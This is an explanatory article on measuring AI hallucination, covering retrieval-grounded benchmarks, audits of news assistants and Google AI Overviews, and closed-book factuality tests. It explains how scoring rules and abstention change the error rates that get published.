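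### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a user asks about the council's decision on the Elm Street library. A typical system takes four steps:

1. It turns the question into search queries and runs them on the web or a private collection.
2. It selects the passages that seem most relevant.
3. It puts the passages and the question into a prompt, and a language model writes the answer.
4. It adds citations, usually links, to show where each statement came from.

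An error can enter at any of these steps, or come from the source itself:

| What went wrong | Answer | Do the retrieved passages support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search found only a report of last year's vote | The council voted to keep the library open. | Yes | No longer |
| The newspaper misprinted the vote, which was 8 to 3 | The council voted 7 to 4. | Yes | No |
| The model misread the right passage | Mayor Ruiz backed the closure. | No | No |
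| The model added a fact from memory | The library opened in 1931. | No | Yes |
| The citation links to the wrong page | Mayor Ruiz opposed the closure. | Yes, but the linked page doesn't | Yes |

The first two answers are faithful to their source, but the source is bad. In the next two, the model misrepresents a good source. Better search would fix the outdated answer but wouldn't stop the model from misreading a passage. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) therefore excludes retrieval errors from its definition of hallucination.

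The misplaced link shows that there are two ways to test citations. A checker can ask whether any of the cited pages supports a sentence or, more strictly, whether the page linked to that sentence does. The stricter test is the one that matters to a reader who clicks the link.

### When the model receives the right passages

The simplest experiments give the model passages directly, without a search step. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models from 2023 this way. Each model answered 989 everyday questions using three retrieved passages for each, described 1,033 restaurants and bars using Yelp's data tables and reviews, and summarised 943 news articles. Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field marked the hallucinated spans in each of the 17,790 responses, and a third reviewer checked the responses where they differed considerably. The two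 annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole responses and 78.8% of spans.

The annotators gave each span one of four labels: evident conflict, subtle conflict, evident baseless information, or subtle baseless information. In one evident conflict, the model wrote that the best 3D ultrasound pictures come between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy. According to the passage, 3D ultrasounds are best in that range, but the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. A subtle conflict might replace a word with a stronger or milder one, while subtle baseless information might be an inference or sentiment that isn't in the passages.

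The table gives the share of responses with at least one hallucinated span:

| Task | All six models | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 29.1% | 4.9% | 7.6% | 51.6% |
| Writing from data tables | 68.6% | 28.1% | 26.3% | 86.0% |
| Summarising news | 29.8% | 7.8% | 5.7% | 46.0% |

The average rate for question answering is a poor guide to any one model, since Llama 2 7B's rate was ten times GPT-4's. The rates for data tables are high partly because annotators counted it as a hallucination when a model treated a blank field as a "no", for example by writing that a bar had no Wi-Fi when the table's Wi-Fi field was blank. Following the strict view, they also counted true statements that weren't in the source, but they flagged both kinds of case so that other researchers could exclude them.

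When answering questions, the models added baseless information far more often than they contradicted the passages. Their answers averaged about 0.5 hallucinated spans regardless of passage length. Summaries averaged 0.29 hallucinated spans for the shortest third of articles and 0.44 for the longest third. The passages and articles were all short by current standards, and the models are now obsolete. Researchers still use the labelled responses to test detectors, as in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

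### An answer also has to be useful

A model can avoid unsupported claims by saying almost nothing. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires a response to answer the user's request as well as stay within the document. In one example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The response "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is faithful, but it fails because it gives no reasons.

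The test has 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to use only that document. The tasks include answering questions, summarizing and rewriting. LLM judges accept a response only if the document supports every claim that needs support. In the first version, a response also failed if all three judges agreed that it didn't address the request. This rule lowered models' average scores by up to three points and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

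Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, kept the requests but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The best score was 83.6% in January 2025 and 74.2% in December, but the drop doesn't show that models got worse, because the judges had changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the top score in December, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1%, GPT-5.1 50.0% and o3 36.2%. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 had reached 76.17%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest.

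The judges' own errors may also hold scores down. Cheng and colleagues tested them on 320 responses that people had rated, and the published precision and recall imply these counts:

| Judge | Faithful responses accepted | Unfaithful responses rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 of 252 (83%) | 33 of 68 (49%) |
| GPT-5 | 183 of 252 (73%) | 46 of 68 (68%) |

The leaderboard averages the two judges' scores. With these error rates, a model that was always faithful would score about 78%, and one that was never faithful would score 42%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% would then correspond to about 90% faithful responses. But o3's 36.2% is below the calculated minimum. Some of its responses may have failed because they didn't address the request, but more likely the judges' error rates differ from model to model. The leaderboard therefore shows large gaps between models more reliably than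 it shows how often any of them is unfaithful.

### When the model has to search

HalluHard tests the whole process, including the search. Fan and colleagues wrote or collected 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and another model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The prompts required a citation for every factual claim. For each subject except programming, the researchers used 100 conversations and sampled five claims from each answer. An LLM judge then searched for the cited source, read its full text where possible, and checked whether the reference was correct and whether the source supported the claim. Claims that failed either check counted as hallucinations, including true statements with the wrong citation.

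Programming answers seldom cite anything, so the judge checked them for software packages, functions and installation commands that don't exist. A response failed if it contained even one.

| Model | Law (claims) | Research papers (claims) | Medical guidelines (claims) | Programming (responses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
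| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |

Search greatly reduced errors about research papers and medical guidelines, but it didn't help GPT-5.2 with law or Opus 4.5 with programming. The published average error rates with search are 30.2% for Opus 4.5 and 38.2% for GPT-5.2, but these averages combine rates per claim with a rate per response. Excluding programming changes them to 30.6% and 45.7%, which roughly doubles the gap between the models.

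Two hundred of the 250 legal questions came from *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues' 2025 study of commercial legal research tools. Fan and colleagues tested general-purpose models on the questions, so the legal results don't measure the error rates of commercial legal tools.

With search, models mostly found real sources but still misreported them. On research papers, search reduced the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but the cited source failed to support 29.5% of its claims. For GPT-5.2 with search, the figures were 6.4% and 51.6%. One model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but described the questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper requires answers that don't change over time. Fan and colleagues suggest that models often miss such details because many papers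 are PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results.

Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. Hallucination rates rose with each turn on the tasks that required citations. They fell on programming tasks, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

The researchers deliberately made the test hard. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. By comparison, GPT-5 with search had already answered 95.1% of SimpleQA's questions correctly. The judge agreed with people on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while the two people agreed with each other on 92.5%. That check covered only ten responses, all about research papers. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

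### News answers judged by journalists

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025) reports the largest study of news answers, by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. In it, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity as the public used them, in 14 languages. Professional journalists rated more than 3,000 responses, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

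The EBU-BBC report found at least one significant problem in 45% of the AI-generated responses it examined. Of all responses, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy errors, such as invented details or outdated information (*Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*). Some had both. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its responses, mainly because of poor sourcing.

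The 45% can include correct answers with poor sources, so it is not a hallucination rate. Even the 20% combines invented information with outdated information, which a model may have copied faithfully from an old page.

The BBC had run a similar study earlier in 2025. The full report by the EBU and BBC shows that, on the BBC's own material, the share of responses with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. This is the best evidence of improvement, because the wider study has no earlier round for comparison. The EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures, which describe the assistants of that year. By July 2026, when it appeared, 10% of respondents in the Reuters Institute's annual survey were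 using chatbots for news.

*Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement, subtly legitimising conspiracy theories. Journalists can penalise these failures when they assess answers, but a program that checks one claim at a time would probably miss them.

### One claim in nine in Google's AI Overviews

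Google's AI Overviews are generated answers with links, shown above other search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers collected the cited pages and used the model Grok 4.1 Fast to split the Overviews into 98,020 atomic claims. The model then compared each claim with all the pages its Overview cited, so a claim with a misplaced link could still count as supported.

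The model classified 89.0% of claims as supported, including 4.4% that the cited pages supported only in broader terms. Another 7.0% did not appear in any cited page, such as a claim that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS. At least one page contradicted 2.7%, such as a claim that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, although the source described a flight around the Moon without entering orbit. For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with one another. The last three groups make up the published rate of 11.0%.

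Other ways of counting give very different rates from the same data:

| What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|
| A claim that a cited page contradicts | 2.7% of claims |
| Any unsupported claim, giving the benefit of the doubt where an Overview also cites social media | 5.3% of claims |
| A claim that is contradicted or missing from the pages | 9.6% of claims |
| The same, plus claims on which the pages disagree | 11.0% of claims |
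| An Overview with at least one such claim | 58.1% of Overviews |

The 5.3% is a lower estimate that allows for pages the researchers didn't collect. These pages, from Facebook, YouTube and similar sites, may have supported some claims that looked unsupported. For this estimate, Xu and colleagues assume that every missing or contradicted claim in an Overview that cites such a site was supported, which is surely too generous. Weather searches also inflated the rate. Google can take a temperature from a live feed, and the cited page may show a different one by the time a researcher's program reads it.

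Two graduate students checked 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 from each category, and agreed with 98. Both errors favored Google. The claim-extraction step missed about one fact in six, so the study didn't check everything in the Overviews.

The average Overview had 13 claims. If errors were independent, an 11% error rate would put at least one error in about 78% of 13-claim Overviews. The actual share was 58%, which suggests that errors cluster in certain answers. In 205 Overviews, fewer than half of the claims had support.

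The share of claims that were supported had little to do with the quality of the cited sites. It was highest for health, at 94.8%, but an answer whose claims are supported can still leave out something important. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of medical Overviews, cites a study of baby care and pregnancy questions in which the vast majority of Overviews omitted basic medical safeguards.

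### Correct answers without support

In another study of AI Overviews, accuracy rose while citation support fell. The AI company Oumi used AI tools to check 4,326 Overviews. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews* (2026) reports that 85% were accurate when Google used Gemini 2 and 91% after it switched to Gemini 3. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56% over the same period.

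Multiplying these figures shows that the share of Overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%. With Gemini 3, users were more likely to get a correct answer but less likely to be able to confirm it from the sources provided. According to TechSpot, Google called the tests flawed and unlike real searches.

The two studies have similar results when both are measured per Overview, although Oumi's result sounds much worse than one unsupported claim in nine. Xu and colleagues found that 41.9% of Overviews had support for every claim, and Oumi's figures imply that about 40% were correct and fully supported. The studies used different searches, so the match may be partly coincidence.

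### Why nobody can rank these rates

A list of the headline figures would make AI Overviews look about four times as reliable as news assistants. The studies counted different things:

| Study | Material | Judge | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Everyday questions with three passages, models of 2023 | Two annotators | An answer with any unsupported span | 29.1% |
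| FACTS Grounding | Requests about long documents | Two LLM judges | A response with any unsupported claim, or one that doesn't address the request | 25.8% for the best model in December 2025 |
| HalluHard | Hard questions, with web search | LLM judge | A claim with a wrong or unsupportive citation; a programming response with invented code | 30.2% and 38.2% |
| EBU and BBC | News questions to four assistants | Journalists | An answer with any significant problem | 45% |
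| Xu and colleagues | Trending Google searches | LLM judge | A claim that the cited pages don't consistently support | 11.0% |

The AI Overviews rate rises from 11.0% to 58.1% when calculated for whole answers, above the 45% for news assistants. Comparing these two rates still isn't fair, because the Overviews rate includes answers with only a minor unsupported detail, while the journalists counted only significant problems.

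Even the same model's results vary widely between tests. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 37.9% of the FACTS Grounding requests and had a hallucination rate of 30.2% on HalluHard with search. In FACTS Search, another of Cheng and colleagues' tests, it looked up answers to 1,884 difficult questions, got 9.9% wrong and declined to answer 16.9%. The judge checked only whether the final answer matched the correct one, not whether any source supported it.

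The AI Overviews study is the most informative about ordinary web search, since it recorded answers that Google actually showed. But it used trending searches, which are unusual, and just over half of them were about sport. The broadcasters' study is a better guide for people who ask assistants about the news, although its figures are from 2025. HalluHard applies to specialists who want detailed answers with references, and its rates would be far too high for someone asking when a shop opens. FACTS Grounding is closest to pasting in a long report and asking about it.

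A missing source also matters less if users don't look for it. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. A false answer harms the rest more, even with a perfect citation, than a true answer whose citation is useless.

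## Answers given from memory

A closed-book answer has no source, so evaluators measure its factuality by comparing it with a reference answer. Much of the difference between published error rates comes from how evaluators treat questions a model declines to answer.

### From misconceptions to short facts

TruthfulQA (2021) is a set of questions built around common misconceptions. A similar question would be "Do people use only a tenth of their brains?" A model may repeat this myth if it appeared many times in the training text. Kalai and colleagues' bound for facts that appear once doesn't explain such errors, because it assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods.

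FActScore (2023) tests longer answers. A model writes a person's biography, and a program splits it into atomic claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. Suppose a model writes that Ana Ruiz is a mayor, was born in 1968, studied law and opposed the closure of a library. If Wikipedia supports everything except the birth year, the score is

$$\frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}} = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75$$

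FActScore does not penalize omissions, so a biography containing only "Ana Ruiz is a mayor" would score 1 if Wikipedia supported that claim. A correct birth year missing from Wikipedia would lower the score, so FActScore is close to the strict view of hallucination, with Wikipedia as the source.

OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) returned to short answers, which are easier to grade. It has 4,326 questions, and a grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the question were "When did the Elm Street library open?" and the right answer were 1931, the grading model should mark "1958" as incorrect and "I don't know" as not attempted. It should also mark "I'm not sure, but I think 1958" as incorrect, although Kim and colleagues wouldn't call that reply a hallucination because it expresses doubt.

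### Repairing SimpleQA

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found that the original SimpleQA test was repetitive and sometimes wrong. It had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Its grading rules could also be too strict about numbers. The reference answer for visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 was 2,111,578, and the rules failed a model that answered 2,111,532.

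The repaired version has 1,000 questions. Late in the process, the researchers dropped 145 of 1,218 questions, mostly because the questions were ambiguous or their sources disagreed. They then accepted numerical answers within a range, which raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4.

Where they had a choice, the researchers kept questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all missed. The error rates are therefore a poor estimate of how often models get everyday questions wrong. This selection may also explain why GPT-4o and two newer Claude models scored 3.5 to 4.4 points lower on the repaired version than on the original.

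The researchers work at Google, and Google's model came first, which is a possible conflict of interest. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* raises the same concern about the company's FACTS tests. The concern is smaller here than with FACTS, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also led on OpenAI's original questions.

SimpleQA's main score, F1, combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. It simplifies to

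$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct}}{\text{all questions} + \text{attempted questions}}$$

The results below are for models without search or other tools. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published shares of correct and attempted answers.

| Model (2025) | Correct | Wrong | Declined | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 52.3 |
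| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% | 24.6 |
| o4-mini | 23.0% | 73.5% | 3.5% | 23.4 |

GPT-5 Mini and o4-mini have almost the same F1, although o4-mini gave three times as many wrong answers. This is because a guess raises F1 on average whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1, or about 26% for GPT-5. At GPT-5's F1, a wrong answer lowers the score only about a third as much as a right answer raises it, so guessing can improve F1 even when the guess is probably wrong.

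### A prompt can turn abstention on or off

How often a model declines to answer depends heavily on what the prompt says about guessing. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test itself, reports on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions when given only the question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%.

In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models in the prompt that the test is "a guessing game" and that wrong answers carry no penalty. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch publishes only the share of correct answers. The instruction makes that share a fairer comparison of models' knowledge, but the test can't measure whether a model would decline a question it can't answer, because it is instructed not to.

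*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test by the company Artificial Analysis that gives models the opposite instruction, that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources.

A grading model labels each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of a type of coke, the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement that the answering model isn't certain counts as not attempted. The grading instructions mark "1.5" as incorrect when the reference answer is software version "1.5.0", so some answers that count as hallucinations are only incomplete.

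The test's main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score of 36 models, at 4.8. Only three models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question, and therefore scored zero, would have ranked fourth. By September 2026, the highest score on the original version was 44, by GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. The highest accuracy had risen from 39% to 67%.

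Version 1.1 followed in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, withdrew the 600 it had published and added new ones, for a total of 3,000. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable. At the start of November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

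### A hallucination rate of 69% with 22% of answers wrong

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which leaves correct answers out of the denominator:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{declined}}$$

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on version 1.1, at 68%. Its main score was 46, which means that it answered 22% of all questions wrongly (68 − 46). Its hallucination rate is this 22% divided by the 32% of questions it failed to answer correctly, or about 69%. About one in four of the answers it gave was false, although a reader could easily take the hallucination rate to mean that seven in ten were.

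Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, so it answered at most about 4% of all questions wrongly. Its main score is below the top three, which implies an accuracy of at most about 48%. At that accuracy, it would answer 2% of all questions wrongly and would decline or only partially answer half of them.

Under this formula, a model's hallucination rate can rise when it answers more questions correctly. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%. If it then answers ten of the declined questions correctly and makes no new errors, its rate rises to 10/30, or 33%.

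Changing the denominator can also reverse a comparison. The table uses results on the original version, including those Artificial Analysis (2026) published for Claude Fable 5.1 in September. The last column leaves out declined and partially correct answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
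|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | 24% | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Over all questions, Haiku and Fable 5.1 make almost the same number of errors, although the published rate makes Haiku look nearly three times as reliable. A definite answer from Haiku is less trustworthy than one from Fable 5.1, since more than half of Haiku's are wrong. The table also shows that the published rate can understate progress. Between GPT-5 and Fable 5.1, it fell only from 81% to 73%, while the share of all questions answered wrongly halved.

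The published rate is still useful for the narrower purpose of showing what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. But a model can score well on it while knowing very little. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably declined nearly every question, had the lowest rate on the original version, at 1%.

### The cost of an error can change the winner

Subtracting one point for each wrong answer is a choice, and Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could subtract only half a point. A general version of the score is

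$$\text{score} = \text{correct} - k \times \text{incorrect}$$

where k is the cost of an error. Gemini 4 Carbon's main score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and 5% wrongly. The table compares it with Fable 5.1 and with Argon, assuming that Argon's accuracy is 48%. The costs are the ones that Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule gives for confidence thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

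| Cost of a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **68** | 59 | 48 |
| 1 | 46 | **54** | 46 |
| 3 | 2 | **45** | 42 |
| 9 | −130 | 18 | **29** |

Fable 5.1 ranks first if the penalty for each error is less than about half a point, and Argon ranks first if it is more than about four points. Someone looking for ideas to check later might reasonably choose Fable 5.1, but either Gemini model would be much safer for a pharmacist who will act on the answer.

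These calculations assume that each model's behaviour stays the same. The prompt stated only that a wrong answer was worse than admitting ignorance, not how much worse. If it had specified a nine-point penalty for errors, the models might have declined to answer more often. Epoch AI's results show how much a short instruction can change that behaviour.

### What search changes

On short factual questions, search removes most errors. With browsing off, GPT-5 in reasoning mode answered 55% of SimpleQA's questions correctly and 40% incorrectly, according to Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, a page that collects benchmark results. With search, GPT-5 answered 95.1% correctly, so at most 4.9% of its answers were wrong. The two results may come from different versions of GPT-5, but Haas and colleagues also report nearly perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified when models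 can use tools.

Wizwand calls GPT-5's 40% a hallucination rate, but it must be the share of all questions answered wrong, because the corresponding figures for o3, 54% correct and 46% wrong, add up to 100%. Artificial Analysis's formula would give a rate of 89% for the same GPT-5 results.

SimpleQA is unusually well suited to search. At least two web references support each answer, so a model only has to find a suitable page and copy a name or date. Detailed questions are harder, and models still made many errors on HalluHard when they could search.

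Newer results isolate the effect of search less well than older ones. In March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.93% on FACTS Parametric, Google's test of answers from memory, and 85.56% on FACTS Search, according to The Aggregate Digest. The two tests use different questions, so the gap of under seven points doesn't measure how much search helps.

Jackson and colleagues argue that models that misjudge what they know search unnecessarily and fail to search when they should. They suggest that a model like Haiku 4.5, which knows little but often says when it doesn't know an answer, may work well with search tools. Knowledge still helps, because a model that doesn't recognise an acronym in a question may search for the wrong thing.

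### Does a good memory go with faithful summaries?

Among the models of 2025, there is little sign that those with higher accuracy from memory tend to be more faithful to supplied documents. The table compares accuracy from memory with two measures of faithfulness, for models with a result on at least one of those two measures.

| Model | Correct from memory (SimpleQA Verified) | Hallucination rate (FaithJudge) | Responses passed (FACTS Grounding) |
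|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 6.7% | 74.2% |
| o3 | 51.6% | – | 36.2% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | – | 69.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8% | 11.9% | – |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 15.9% | – |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 32.7% | 9.8% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 6.3% | 69.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered half as many questions correctly from memory as Gemini 2.5 Pro but was about as faithful on FaithJudge. GPT-5 and o3 answered about the same number correctly, yet GPT-5 passed nearly twice as many FACTS Grounding requests. Judge error may explain part of that gap, but the gap is too large to dismiss. The contrast was greatest for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had the lowest hallucination rate on Vectara's newer summarisation test but came last of 13 models on SimpleQA Verified, with 10.2% of its answers correct and 73.8% wrong.

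Caution doesn't seem to carry over from one task to the other either. Flash-Lite, whose summaries were faithful, attempted 84% of the SimpleQA Verified questions even though it could answer few of them correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% of the same questions when Epoch AI gave it no further instructions, but more than 10% of its summaries failed Vectara's test. This is possibly because the tasks require different kinds of restraint. A model answering from memory has to detect when it lacks a fact, while a model writing a summary has to leave out facts missing from the source, even ones it may well have learned.
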